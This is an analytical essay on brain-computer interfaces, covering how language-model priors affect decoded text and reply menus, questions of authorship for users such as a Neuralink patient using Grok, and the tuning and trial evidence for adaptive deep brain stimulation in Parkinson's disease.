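*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the second version of Brain2Qwerty with and without its language model, so readers can see what the model contributes. The researchers used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, to record nine people for ten hours each as they typed a total of 22,000 sentences.

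*Text Without Typing* explains the steps. An encoder converts the recording into characters, and a second network groups the encoder's output into words and produces a numerical summary of each. A language model, Qwen3-4B, receives both the characters and the summaries and writes the sentence. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* compares this with the encoder alone and with the earlier version's method, which passed the encoder's characters to an n-gram model:

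| System | Words wrong | Characters wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 28% |
| Encoder and n-gram model | 43% | 26% |
| Encoder and large language model | 39% | 31% |

The large language model gets more words right than the n-gram model but also more characters wrong. When they fail, the n-gram model tends to leave a misspelled string close to what the person typed, while the large model may write a different sentence. One participant typed "cars are not allowed on this road", and the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs".

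The developers consider the word score more relevant because communication depends on meaning. That is reasonable when the sentence is roughly right. But a reader can tell from a garbled string that something went wrong, and can't tell from a fluent but incorrect sentence about stairs. A score that counts both as failures doesn't measure this difference.

The prior accounts for only part of the improvement from 55% to 39%, because the language model also receives word summaries from the brain recording, which give it some neural evidence that the n-gram model lacks. The participants were healthy people who actually moved their fingers, so the split between signal and prior may differ for someone with paralysis.

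Published error rates suggest that language models contribute a great deal to the output of speech implants. *Decoding the decoder* (2026) reports a phoneme error rate of 14.3% and cites a rival system, with heavier language processing, that gets 5.77% of words wrong. If one phoneme in seven is wrong, a four-phoneme word comes out intact about 54% of the time. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different systems, but a word error rate near 6% would be hard to reach from such phonemes without a strong model of English.

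The best entries in public competitions add another language stage. According to *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025), they run several decoders and use a large language model to merge the outputs. A better score may therefore come from better decoding of brain activity or from better prediction of English text.

### A neural share of 0.914

Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues tried to measure the two contributions directly in one of two preprints they posted in August 2026. They used recordings from a P300 speller, a much older kind of interface. The user watches a grid of letters that flash in groups, and scalp electrodes pick up a response about 300 milliseconds after a flash that includes the letter the user wants.

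*AI corrects brain computer interface spelling errors* (Yesil Science, 2026) describes a re-decoding of 3,373 selections by 47 people with ALS, which combined the neural evidence with each of 25 language models. On average, an estimated 91.4% of the shift in the letters' probabilities came from the neural signal and 8.6% from the language model's prior. In 4.4% of selections, the combined system chose the right letter when the neural evidence alone would have missed it.

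A simple version of the measure, for illustration, takes the logarithm of the odds that each source contributes and compares their sizes. If the signal favours a letter 1,000 to 1 and the prior favours it 2 to 1, the neural share is 6.9 / (6.9 + 0.7), or 91%. In the "Marnie" example, where the signal contributes 3 to 1 and the prior favours the alternative 20 to 1, the neural share is 27%.

In most selections the signal may be so strong that the prior hardly matters, while in a few the prior decides the letter. The prior's median share was 2.9%, well below its mean, which fits this pattern. An average of 0.914 does not mean that users determined 91.4% of the letters, and it is a poor guide to the selections that the prior decided, which are the ones that matter here. The 4.4% counts only the wrong letters that the prior corrected. Judging whether the prior helps also requires knowing how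 often it replaced a letter that the signal had right.

The figure probably doesn't carry over to speech implants either. A P300 speller can keep flashing the letters until the evidence is strong, but an implant that decodes 56 words per minute has about a second per word, and its prior covers whole phrases.

### When the language model rewrites the text

The other preprint concerns intent drift, in which a language model changes the meaning of noisy decoded text while making it fluent. Yesil Science's *AI changes the meaning of brain signals* (2026) describes how Gorenshtein and colleagues corrupted messages with simulated typing errors and had 20 open-weight language models correct them, producing 4.2 million outputs. They then judged whether each output kept its original meaning. For phrases like those that people with ALS store for later use, drift reportedly rose from 2.2% with no errors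 to 60.3% when 40% of the characters were wrong.

The models' stated confidence was poorly calibrated. If it had been well calibrated, at most 10% of the outputs with a confidence of 90% or more would have been unfaithful to the message, but 28.4% were. Still, given one faithful and one unfaithful output, the faithful one had the higher score 83% of the time. A developer could therefore use the scores to rank outputs, but shouldn't show them to users as probabilities.

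The researchers also tried more cautious policies, such as making fewer edits or leaving doubtful messages uncorrected. These reduced drift, but the best policy still changed the meaning of 18 messages in 100. Once 20% to 30% of the characters were wrong, the models produced more fluent errors than successful repairs.

That is a realistic amount of corruption for some systems. Brain2Qwerty's encoder gets 28% of characters wrong before a language model processes its output. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (Khanday, 2026) reports 23.8% for an implant in a person with ALS, without an external language model. A language model could still do more good than harm in either system, because real decoders can pass on more than a string of characters. These error rates are a good reason to keep that extra information rather than have a chatbot tidy up the text alone.

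The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because an ensemble of models agreed only moderately with human consensus on a panel of 2,281 items (a kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Whether a meaning has changed probably depends partly on who judges it.

### Why the two results don't conflict

The 0.914 and the 60.3% come from different setups and measure different things. In the P300 study, the software combines the prior with the neural evidence for every letter, so a clear signal can override the prior. In the simulation, the language model receives only the finished text, which doesn't show how certain each selection was. The model may therefore change a letter the user selected with near certainty to fit one that was almost a coin toss.

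The units also differ. A speller that gets 95% of letters right produces a flawless 30-letter message only about 21% of the time. The same device could therefore have a neural share above 90% for every letter and still pass on at least one error in about four out of five messages to a language model that rewrote the text afterwards. *Connecting a P300 speller to a large language model* proposes using a language model to correct the speller's output in this way.

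T15's system is closer to the P300 study, because OPT only rescores candidates that already fit his signal. The final stage of Brain2Qwerty's second version is closer to the simulation, although its language model also receives neural evidence.

Neither preprint can show what happens when a person uses such a system live. The ALS patients had made their selections earlier and never saw the new output, and the simulation had no users. A real user might reject most of the drifted sentences. He might also let some through because correcting them is tiring, or learn to avoid words the decoder tends to replace. Avoiding those words would raise the accuracy score but limit what he says.

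### Removing the prior and marking guesses

The simplest audit is to run the decoder without the language model and see what changes. Researchers already do a version of this when they report phoneme error. *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (2025) defines phoneme error using only the network's own best guesses, whereas word error includes a search with an n-gram language model. Khanday's 23.8% comes from a similar test on characters.

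Even without an external language model, a decoder can have expectations about language, because a network trained on thousands of English sentences can learn which sounds or letters tend to follow each other. In *Decoding the decoder*, a word-level decoder with random starting weights did about as well as one pretrained on a large body of text, and the paper suggests that much of the useful structure comes from the decoding task itself.

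The reverse audit removes the brain signal. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) did this with the first Brain2Qwerty, replacing the MEG recordings with synthetic signals that kept the timing of the keystrokes. Accuracy, averaged so that each character counts equally, fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, close to the chance level of about 3.5%. The system therefore depends on brain activity. But this result is an average over many sentences, and a user needs to know how much the particular sentence on the screen depends on their brain activity.

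Software could run the first audit on each sentence. In the "Marnie" example, the neural evidence alone gives "Marnie" 75%, but adding the prior gives "money" 87%. Because the two answers differ, the software could underline "money" as a guess and offer "Marnie" beside it. A decoder with many phoneme errors relies on the prior constantly, so marking every word the prior changed would probably be too much, and it would be more useful to mark only those where the neural evidence clearly favoured a different word.

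Another proposal is for the decoder to withhold an answer when its confidence is low. Kim, Ko and Lee (2025), in *Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG*, describe a decoder for spoken commands that combines several networks, calibrates their confidence and can abstain. The developer sets the confidence threshold. With a higher threshold, the system answers fewer commands, but a larger share of its answers are right.

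With a strong prior, a confidence threshold can block a correct word and let a wrong one through. Suppose the user says another rare name so clearly that the signal favours it 30 to 1, against the same 20-to-1 prior. The decoder chooses the name with only 60% confidence, whereas it chose "money" wrongly in the earlier example with 87% confidence. A threshold of 80% would hold back the name and print "money". The abstention rule should therefore check the neural evidence separately, as well as the combined score.

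### What a correction costs

With his first interface, T15 could fix a wrong word only by saying the whole sentence again. Peracha and colleagues describe three later designs. The first offered alternative sentences, the second added alternatives for single words on a separate screen, and the third put both on one screen with more editing tools. After editing, 40%, 41% and 59% of sentences were fully correct, respectively, while his average time per correction rose from 19 to 34 to 62 seconds.

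The researchers take this as a sign that T15 found the last design worth his time. That seems right, but corrections still took him a long time. Sentences that he successfully fixed word by word averaged 18 words and took 46 seconds to correct, compared with about 19 seconds to say them at his usual speed. He understandably left a quarter of his sentences at "mostly correct", especially in conversation, where the other person is waiting.

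Another language model, ModernBERT, suggests the alternative words on the correction screen. It has its own prior, so a rare name may be missing from the suggestions for the same reason it was left out of the decoded sentence. Typing the word avoids this problem. When T15 used the on-screen keyboard to replace a word, 76% of the sentences ended up fully correct, the best result of any editing tool. These tools all start from a sentence he has tried to say, unlike a menu of generated replies.

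The people around him can also use his rating to judge how far to trust the text. The rating also protects the decoder's recalibration, because software trained on the language model's version without his confirmation would learn that the neural pattern for "Marnie" means "money". T15 told the researchers that he presses the wrong rating on fewer than 1% of sentences, though they could not check this independently.

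### Words the user did not mean to say

In the cases so far, the user was trying to speak. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues studied whether an implant could also decode inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. They worked with T15 and three other people with paralysis or severely impaired speech. In all four, inner speech produced patterns in motor cortex that resembled those of attempted speech but were weaker.

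Some users would welcome an implant that decodes inner speech, because attempting to speak is tiring. In a real-time test with a 125,000-word vocabulary, T15 and another participant imagined sentences the researchers had given them, and the decoder got between 26% and 54% of the words wrong. However, a decoder trained only on attempted speech could also decode inner speech better than chance, so an ordinary speech implant might pick up words its user never meant to say.

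The researchers then looked for inner speech they hadn't asked for. One participant, T12, memorised a sequence of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers could decode the order of the arrows from a speech area of her motor cortex, presumably because she was repeating "up, right, up" to herself. The effect disappeared when she had only one arrow to remember, and it grew stronger when they told her to memorise the words instead of the picture.

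In another task, T15 and a second participant, T16, silently counted coloured shapes, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. An ordinary language model could have produced that result by itself, because "four" often follows "three". Kunz and colleagues therefore used a model that allowed only number words and ignored their order. Removing the prior on word order makes the finding much more convincing.

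When the researchers asked participants to think about something such as a favourite film quote, the decoder produced mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Nobody in the study decoded complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. The researchers sensibly chose not to publish the phrases because they couldn't tell whether these reflected the participants' thoughts. When the signal is this weak, a plausible phrase may come mostly from the language model, and someone could easily mistake it for a confession.

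Even an accurate transcript of a private thought would fail to serve the user's intention, because he did not intend to say it. Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards, one of them for implants that decode attempted speech. They trained the network on examples of inner speech labeled "silence", and it learned to ignore inner speech while decoding attempted speech about as well as before. This worked partly because average neural activity differs between inner and attempted speech, even in a participant who can move only his eyes. They tested this safeguard on recordings but not in live use.

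The other safeguard, for implants that decode inner speech on purpose, keeps the system locked until the user thinks of a keyword. In real-time tests with T12, the system correctly detected the keyword, or its absence, 98.75% of the time, which corresponds to one mistake in 80 trials. That is promising for one participant in a short test, but a device worn for ten hours a day would have many more chances to unlock by accident.

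Of the two safeguards, the silence labels leave engineers to decide during training what counts as an attempt to speak, while the keyword lets the user decide when to start. T15's "privacy mode" stops the system from saving data, but decoding continues as normal.

Even with a keyword lock, the system can decode a stray thought while it is unlocked, so the user would still need a chance to see each sentence before anyone else hears it. T15's interface gives him that chance by reading a sentence aloud only when he chooses to play it, although anyone who can see his screen can read the words as they appear.

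## Interfaces that propose whole replies

A speech implant decodes words the user tries to say. In some newer interfaces, a language model instead drafts several replies, and the user's neural signal only selects one. For example, when a friend asks "Are you coming on Saturday?", the screen offers eight answers. The decoder may identify the user's choice perfectly, but nearly all of the wording comes from the model.

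An interface that proposes whole replies can work with any device that lets a person select something on a screen. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *OpenAI's AI-Powered Chat Feature for Synchron's Brain-Computer Interface (BCI)*, describes a feature that generates message prompts for users of Synchron's implant.

### Three bits and forty characters

Information theory measures choices in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Selecting one of eight equally likely replies takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Spelling a 40-character reply with 26 letters and a space takes

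$$40 \times \log_2 27 \approx 190 \text{ bits}$$

if every character is equally likely. English is much more predictable than that. A common estimate is about one bit per character once the preceding text is known, so 40 bits is a fairer figure. Even then, the user supplies less than a tenth of the information that determines the words. The model and the conversation so far supply the rest.

A user who chooses from a menu of eight replies supplies three bits, which can be enough for an important decision. Agreeing to an operation takes only one bit, and someone who just wants to accept an invitation may not care how the sentence is phrased. The menu becomes a problem when the user wants to say something that isn't on it. Supplying 40 bits would let them pick out one message from about a trillion, rather than one of eight written by the same model.

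A neural share, like the 91% that Yesil Science reports for letter-by-letter spelling, would not measure the model's influence on which replies are offered. If the software treats all eight replies as equally likely, the neural share of the choice is 100%, even though the model wrote all eight.

### From suggested words to suggested phrases

*ChatBCI* (Hong, Wang and Najafizadeh, 2024) describes an intermediate design from Rutgers University in which the model suggests words. The system is a P300 speller with 40 keys: 26 letters, four keys for spaces, deletions and finishing, and ten for suggestions. After each selection, the software sends the text so far to GPT-3.5, which returns words that could complete or continue it. Someone who has spelled "I would" might see "like". Every row and column flashes eight times before the software chooses a key, so each selection takes 24.56 seconds.

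Seven healthy volunteers each made up a sentence about a picture and then copied it out. This took an average of 27.6 minutes letter by letter and 10.4 minutes with suggestions, and the average number of selections fell from 44 to 17. The volunteers could ignore all the suggestions because the letters and two delete keys stayed on the screen. One volunteer, whose selections were right only 72% of the time, was slightly slower with suggestions than without.

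In another task, the volunteers improvised a sentence beginning with "H" and used suggested words wherever possible. They averaged 62 characters with 11 selections, or 8.5 characters per minute. The fastest volunteer produced a text that starts "home decor magazine subscription trends design ideas" and continues in the same way for 104 characters. The task didn't ask volunteers to write something they wanted to say, so this isn't exactly a failure, but it suggests how easily a menu can keep a text going when the user has no particular message in mind.

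A different volunteer wrote "Here it begins where they commence to undertake their adventure". By the volunteer's own count, two of the 11 selections were wrong, and volunteers did not correct errors in this task. The first selection was the required "H" and each of the others added a word, so two of the ten words were not the ones the volunteer had aimed for, and a reader cannot tell which.

Hong and colleagues report an information transfer rate of about 65 bits per minute for the improvised sentences, which they calculate by multiplying the information in each selection by the number of characters it produced. But a choice among 40 keys carries at most 5.3 bits, or 13 bits per minute at 24.56 seconds per choice. The users' choices can therefore account for only about a fifth of the reported rate, and the rest comes from letters that GPT-3.5 filled in.

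The successor system, ChatBCI-Assist, suggests whole phrases. Rutgers announced it in November 2026 as one of the fastest non-invasive interfaces of its kind, according to Targeted News Service, and the study appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Biomedical Engineering*. Łysoń (2026), in *Pisanie myślami przyspieszyło bez operacji. Naukowcy pokazali potencjał AI*, reports that the researchers adapted its language model to the needs of people with ALS. The model bases its suggestions on the user's earlier choices and the conversation. The system also varies the number of flashes.

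Ten healthy participants wrote 19.7 characters per minute when they had to reproduce a sentence exactly, and 30.7 when only the meaning had to match. These speeds were nearly two and three times those with ordinary dictionary suggestions, and participants found the system less tiring. They could reject the suggestions and spell the words themselves. The model runs on a local computer, so private messages do not have to go to a remote service, whereas ChatBCI sent them to one. The system has not yet been tested on people with ALS.

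Łysoń rightly warns that the system does not read the brain three times as fast. In the meaning-based mode, the model can write most of the message, so the character count rises more than the number of choices the user makes. In an example from *无需逐字拼写* (张, 2026), a user who wants to say "I want water" might select "Please pour me a glass of water". In English, that is 31 characters instead of 12, so a score based on the finished text would more than double for the same request. Few people would mind the added "please", and the user does get his water sooner, but the speed score does not measure whether a rewording changes what he meant.

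### A chatbot behind a Neuralink cursor

Brad Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has ALS and cannot speak. His implant lets him move a cursor, which he uses to operate ordinary software, including chatbots. In 2025 he invited questions on the social network X and had Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, draft answers.

Tangermann, in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*, retells the case from MIT Technology Review. One reply contained the phrase "typing this straight from my brain," a comparison of Smith's early cursor to a drunk mouse, and several em dashes, which chatbots use a lot. Smith told the magazine that he had asked Grok to use an existing text to give full answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said.

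The line about typing straight from his brain is misleading about who wrote the words, although he did control the cursor that way. Testing the implant's accuracy would not reveal this, because the cursor could go exactly where he wanted while the chatbot wrote the text. His approval of the text matters a lot here because it described how he learned to use the cursor, which he could check against his own memory. His approval would matter less on a subject he knew little about.

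Smith has also described using a suggestion when a friend wanted a gift idea for a girlfriend who loves horses. He chose the option that recommended a bouquet of carrots and called the idea "creative and funny". He was happy to pass the joke on, but he talks about it as someone else's. Software can read his writing aloud in a clone of his former voice, so a listener may hear the chatbot's wording in what sounds like Smith's voice.

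Eran Klein, a neurologist at the University of Washington, told the magazine that there is "a trade-off between speed and accuracy". Tangermann worries instead that Musk, who controls Neuralink, xAI and X, could perhaps influence what Smith appears to say. Tangermann gives no evidence that this has happened. But a chatbot's developer can influence its users without interfering in any particular message, because training and default settings affect which drafts appear, and a user who sees only those drafts may not notice what is missing.

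### Three ways to make a message one's own

Smith accepts responsibility for the content without claiming to have composed it. Philosophical accounts of authorship differ over which of these matters.

Smith's chatbot answers are at best partly his if authorship requires control of the wording. That requirement is too strict for many ordinary messages. Someone who signs a printed birthday card has sent his own greeting, although a stranger wrote it. Wording still matters, because people express themselves through their choice of words as well as the information they convey, so a joke in someone else's style can feel wrong even when every fact in it is right.

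An endorsement account handles the card better. On this account, a message is the user's own if he understands it and stands behind it, whoever drafted it. A weaker account requires only that he be able to stop a message from going out. This veto protects him from having words forced on him, but people let many things pass without agreeing with them.

In *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, Kong (2026) defines decision-level agency as the experience of originating and committing to one's own decisions or intentions. Kong distinguishes this from the experience of controlling one's body and of causing an outside effect, and argues that generative AI can influence people while they are forming a decision, before they act.

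That describes reply suggestion well, since the menu appears before the user has chosen anything. But the definition combines originating an idea with committing to it, and a menu lets a user do the second without the first, as Smith did with the carrots. Kong is also describing an experience, and a user may feel that he decided on a reply even if he would never have thought of it without the menu. The proposal's most useful point for designers may be that people also exercise agency when they revise or withhold an intention. An interface that makes a message easy to accept but hard to change or refuse therefore supports only part of deciding.

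### When a better answer takes twenty minutes

Suppose a man's daughter invites him to dinner. He wants to reply, "I want to come but I hate people watching me eat". At ChatBCI's pace, spelling these 48 characters would take almost 20 minutes even without mistakes. The menu offers "Thanks, but I'm too tired tonight", which takes 25 seconds to select. He selects it because his daughter is waiting.

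On that account, the message isn't really his because he did not control the wording. But by the same reasoning, it wouldn't be his even if he really had been tired and the suggestion had said exactly what he meant. The account therefore leaves out the actual problem, that he gave his daughter a false reason. If she had known the real one, she might have offered to eat with him alone.

The veto account has the opposite problem. He passes its test because he could have rejected the suggestion, but typing a reply himself would have taken 20 minutes. Kong cites evidence that coercion can reduce some measures linked to agency even when people carry out the action normally. A slow keyboard is not coercion, but it can also put pressure on a decision without affecting how well the user carries it out.

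He endorsed sending the message, given the effort the alternative would have taken, but he did not endorse what it says. So endorsement is the most useful of these tests if it applies to the content and the user can easily refuse. In practice, this means asking whether he would keep the message if changing it took no effort.

Researchers could measure this by showing users a sample of their sent messages later, when nobody is waiting for an answer, and asking which ones they would have changed. Changing the reason a message gives would matter much more than changing an adjective. The answers could also keep a system like ChatBCI-Assist, which uses earlier choices as context, from offering the man similar excuses again.

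Designers can also make it faster to give a better answer. Three menus of eight options each, covering whether he is coming, why and in what tone, would allow 512 different messages (9 bits). Choosing from all three would take about 74 seconds at ChatBCI's pace. A key for "not quite what I mean" would add 25 seconds and at least prompt his daughter to ask.

### Why accepting a suggestion means less when the alternative is silence

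This may seem unfair, since other writers use help without anyone questioning their authorship. Phones suggest replies, assistants draft letters, and politicians read speeches that someone else wrote. Other communication aids already offer similar help. *Towards Predictive Communication* describes SpeakFaster, a typing aid based on a language model. People without a disability made 57% fewer physical selections with it, and it also helped two people with ALS who type with their eyes.

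The objection is right that we shouldn't demand more originality from people just because they use a neural device. Smith can take responsibility for Grok's words if a politician can take responsibility for a speechwriter's.

Someone with a phone can reject a suggested reply and type something else in a few seconds, so if he accepts one, it probably says roughly what he wants. A person who would otherwise have to spell for 20 minutes or stay silent may accept almost anything that isn't plainly wrong, so his acceptance is weaker evidence that the message is what he meant. Other people also have fewer ways to check. They can compare a politician's speeches with his interviews, but if all of a man's messages come from the same menu, his family has no recent sample of how he would put things himself.

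These problems are not a good reason to take the menu away. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on MIT's computing website, argues that withholding AI-based interfaces from people who cannot communicate is not ethically neutral. It cites surveys in which people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, report severe distress before they can communicate and a meaningful quality of life once they can. Letter-by-letter spelling is not always a realistic alternative. In the ChatBCI study, one healthy volunteer spent 40 minutes on one sentence without suggestions, lost concentration and left it unfinished. Spelling this way might well be harder for someone with advanced ALS.

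The essay also compares a motor cortex decoder to repairing a broken wire between intention and action. The comparison doesn't fit a reply menu, because the user never tried to say most of the words it produces. This hardly matters for small talk, where a quick, slightly wrong reply may be much better than none. But if a doctor asks about pain or consent, the menu should offer short, literal answers such as "yes", "no" and "ask me another way", without adding reasons. Everyone will then know who chose the words, and the doctor can ask about the reasons one at a time.

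## Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), an implanted device sends electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain. To treat Parkinson's disease, surgeons usually place the electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus or the internal globus pallidus, two small structures involved in controlling movement. Conventional DBS delivers a constant current, but symptoms ease when a dose of levodopa, the main drug, takes effect and return as it wears off. A current that suits the hours when the drug has worn off may be too strong while it is working, when it can cause slurred speech or dyskinesia (involuntary movements).

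Adaptive DBS adjusts the stimulation current automatically in response to a biomarker, usually the strength of rhythmic electrical activity near the electrodes in the beta band (13 to 30 Hz). Beta activity tends to be high when patients are slow and stiff, and both levodopa and stimulation reduce it. The controller doesn't decode a command, because the patient isn't trying to send one. Its designers assume that a patient with high beta activity needs more current, whereas designers of cursor decoders assume that the user wants to reach a target.

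### One threshold or two

The best-studied system is Medtronic's Percept implant. Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024) describe its two modes in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*. In both, the implant measures the signal's power in a narrow band around the patient's own peak and compares it with a threshold.

In single-threshold mode, the current rises to an upper limit when beta stays above the threshold for a set time of 200 to 500 milliseconds. It returns to a lower limit when beta stays below the threshold. Each change takes about 250 milliseconds, fast enough to cut short the long bursts of beta that accompany symptoms. In dual-threshold mode, the current rises while beta is above the upper threshold, falls while beta is below the lower one, and otherwise stays constant. By default it takes 2.5 minutes to rise and 5 minutes to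 fall, so it follows the slower effects of medication.

For example, suppose a clinician allows currents from 1.7 to 2.3 milliamps (mA). These are close to the average limits that Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, report for patients on the commercial device. The dual thresholds are 100 and 200 in arbitrary units, and the single threshold is 150. If beta stays at one level for each minute, and the ramp times apply to the full range of current, the two modes behave as follows:

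| Minute | Beta | Current at end of minute, dual threshold | Current at end of minute, single threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 1.70 mA | 2.30 mA |
| 2 | 240 | 1.94 mA | 2.30 mA |
| 3 | 220 | 2.18 mA | 2.30 mA |
| 4 | 160 | 2.18 mA | 2.30 mA |
| 5 | 130 | 2.18 mA | 1.70 mA |
| 6 | 80 | 2.06 mA | 1.70 mA |
| 7 | 70 | 1.94 mA | 1.70 mA |

The fall in beta after minute 3 could be due to the extra current, a pill taking effect or both. The controller responds the same way whatever the cause, and neither mode measures how well the patient is moving or speaking.

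### Who sets the limits

Medtronic chose the range of frequencies the device can track, the two control rules and the default ramp times. The clinician picks the frequency band, the thresholds and the limits on current. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), the software accepts limits from 0 to 25.5 mA, so the clinician must find a safe range.

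In the main trial, clinicians set the upper current limit with the patient off medication, at the highest safe current that controlled symptoms with minimal side effects. They set the lower limit with the patient on medication, at the lowest current that still controlled symptoms. For the dual thresholds, they measured beta for 30 seconds with the patient off medication. The average at the lower current limit became the upper threshold, and the average at the upper limit became the lower threshold.

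The clinician therefore judges the symptoms directly during these visits, and afterwards the device uses beta as a proxy for that judgement. Half a minute of recording in a clinic can be a poor guide to beta levels at home. For one of Busch and colleagues' eight patients, thresholds based on clinic recordings were too high, so the current stayed at its lower limit while the patient still had symptoms. For the others, the researchers used several days of recordings from home. Even so, in 6 of the 16 brain hemispheres the current was stuck at one of its limits at the first follow-up. Patients needed between 4 and 13 programming visits, about 8 on average.

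The patient's main power is to pause adaptive mode, which returns stimulation to a constant level that the clinician has programmed. Some patients on constant stimulation can also adjust the current within a set range. In Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), a patient named Benjamin complains that adaptive mode took away these small adjustments and that he needed the clinic for every change.

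### The ADAPT-PD trial

The pivotal trial, ADAPT-PD, took place at ten centres in the US, Canada and Europe. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports on its main group of 68 people, who were already stable on constant stimulation. Participants spent about a month on their usual settings, and clinicians then took up to two months to tune the two adaptive modes. Participants then used each mode they could tolerate for 30 days, in random order if they could tolerate both. They knew that the stimulation was adaptive, but not which mode they were using.

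Participants kept diaries of their "on" time, when their symptoms were well controlled. Adaptive stimulation succeeded for a participant if it did not reduce their "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia by two hours or more a day, compared with constant stimulation. The goal was success in at least 50% of participants, and the rate was 91% with two thresholds and 79% with one.

These percentages are easy to misread, because a person who lost an hour and a half of good time every day would count as a success. The two-hour limit replaced an original limit of one standard deviation, which the FDA found could make a false positive too likely. The new limit was stricter, but because it was set after the fact, the agency treated the results as descriptive and drew no formal statistical conclusions from them.

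Medtronic's *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, an overview of the trial, reports an average gain of 1.3 good hours a day with two thresholds and 0.6 with one. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, point out that individual results varied widely. With two thresholds, 22 people did better than on constant stimulation and 13 did worse. With one, 13 did better and 16 did worse. They also suggest that reprogramming an ordinary stimulator might produce a similar gain. Some of the average gain may not be due to adaptation, because participants knew they had the new treatment and had just had up to two months of careful tuning.

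Most side effects appeared during tuning, when 12 people had worse Parkinson's symptoms and 13 had dyskinesia. Reprogramming resolved all the stimulation-related problems from this phase except one case of insomnia. In the 30-day periods, 13 of 45 people had side effects from stimulation, none of them serious.

After these periods, 44 of the 45 chose to stay on adaptive stimulation, which Medtronic presents as 98% preferring it. However, 23 of the original 68 had already left, largely because they had no usable signal or for personal reasons. Anyone who found a mode unacceptable during tuning did not go on to test it. The 98% therefore describes people who had already accepted at least one adaptive mode. Of 28 people asked which mode they preferred, 11 said two thresholds and 10 said one, so neither was a clear favourite.

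Patients' preferences also don't match their diaries very well. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that about 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though it gave them less good on-time. They suggest these patients may have valued steadier symptoms or a greater sense of control. Some may also have expected the newer treatment to be better. Either way, a controller that maximised the diary score would not necessarily give patients what they prefer.

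### A personalised signal, approvals and later studies

In 2024, Oehrn and colleagues published a much smaller trial that compared adaptive and constant stimulation more rigorously. Four people received both kinds in random order without knowing which was active, according to a summary by Omnicuris. The researchers looked for neural signals that tracked each patient's medication state and remaining symptoms. They then used gamma activity, at roughly 60 to 90 cycles per second, because it followed these changes better than beta did. Adaptive stimulation reduced the time patients spent with bothersome movement symptoms without worsening other symptoms. The trial shows that the approach can work, but four participants are too few to estimate how often it would.

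The Percept's adaptive feature has been available in Japan since 2020 and in Europe since January 2025. The FDA approved it on 20 February 2025. Existing implants already had the feature, but it was disabled, so clinicians can turn it on through software, without surgery. Later changes to such software raise separate regulatory questions. Medtronic (2025) called the US release "the largest commercial launch of brain-computer interface technology ever". By June 2026, Florin and Kühn (2026) had described adaptive DBS as part of routine clinical practice.

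Busch and colleagues' study is an early report on that practice. Patients' average well-being, rated on questionnaires at home, rose from 5.9 to 6.7 points after the switch to adaptive stimulation. Of the seven patients who completed programming, three had a statistically significant improvement and six of the seven stayed on adaptive stimulation. The study was not blinded, so expectations may have contributed to the improvement here too.

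Other researchers are looking for controllers suited to walking. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes one that responds to the length of beta bursts, because these last longer when patients freeze while walking. At 140 pulses per second, this controller improved both gait and general movement scores about as much as constant stimulation did. At 60, it improved gait but not slowness or tremor. The choice of pulse rate can therefore favour one symptom over another before the controller adapts anything. *Neurotech has a timing problem* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) notes that "the clinical objective still has to be chosen" in its discussion of two other gait studies.

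### How well beta tracks symptoms

Beta is most closely related to slowness of movement and, to a lesser extent, stiffness. Across patients, it explains about 17% to 20% of the variance in the severity of movement symptoms, according to Koeglsperger and colleagues, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.41 to 0.45. The controller, however, depends on how closely beta follows changes in one patient's symptoms from hour to hour, and that relationship could be stronger than the one across patients.

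Beta is less closely linked to other symptoms. It does not track tremor reliably, and researchers have no robust marker for freezing of gait. Patients with tremor nevertheless did no worse on adaptive stimulation in recent studies, perhaps because the current never drops below a level the clinician has found adequate. Beta also has little consistent relationship with mood, and researchers are testing other signals for that.

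Some patients have no beta signal that the device can use. In ADAPT-PD, clinicians found a suitable signal in 57 of 68 people (84%). The true rate may be lower, because some centres checked for a signal before enrolling people.

The device can also register other electrical activity as beta. When one of Busch and colleagues' patients walked, movement artefacts pushed the reading over the upper threshold, and the device raised the current. Dyskinesia can produce the same kind of artefact. The extra current can then aggravate the dyskinesia, which produces more artefacts and raises the current again, until it reaches its upper limit. The researchers reduced the problem by taking the signal from the less affected side of the brain, lowering the current's upper limit and making the controller wait longer before responding.

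### When the signal improves and speech does not

Suppose a woman cares most about her speech, which becomes slurred when the current exceeds 1.9 mA. When her medication has worn off, her beta is 240 at 1.7 mA and falls by 15 for every extra 0.1 mA. With thresholds of 100 and 200, the controller raises the current until beta drops below 200, at just under 2.0 mA, and holds it there. She is less stiff, but her family can't understand her. Her clinician's recordings would show beta in its target range, so the device would appear well tuned.

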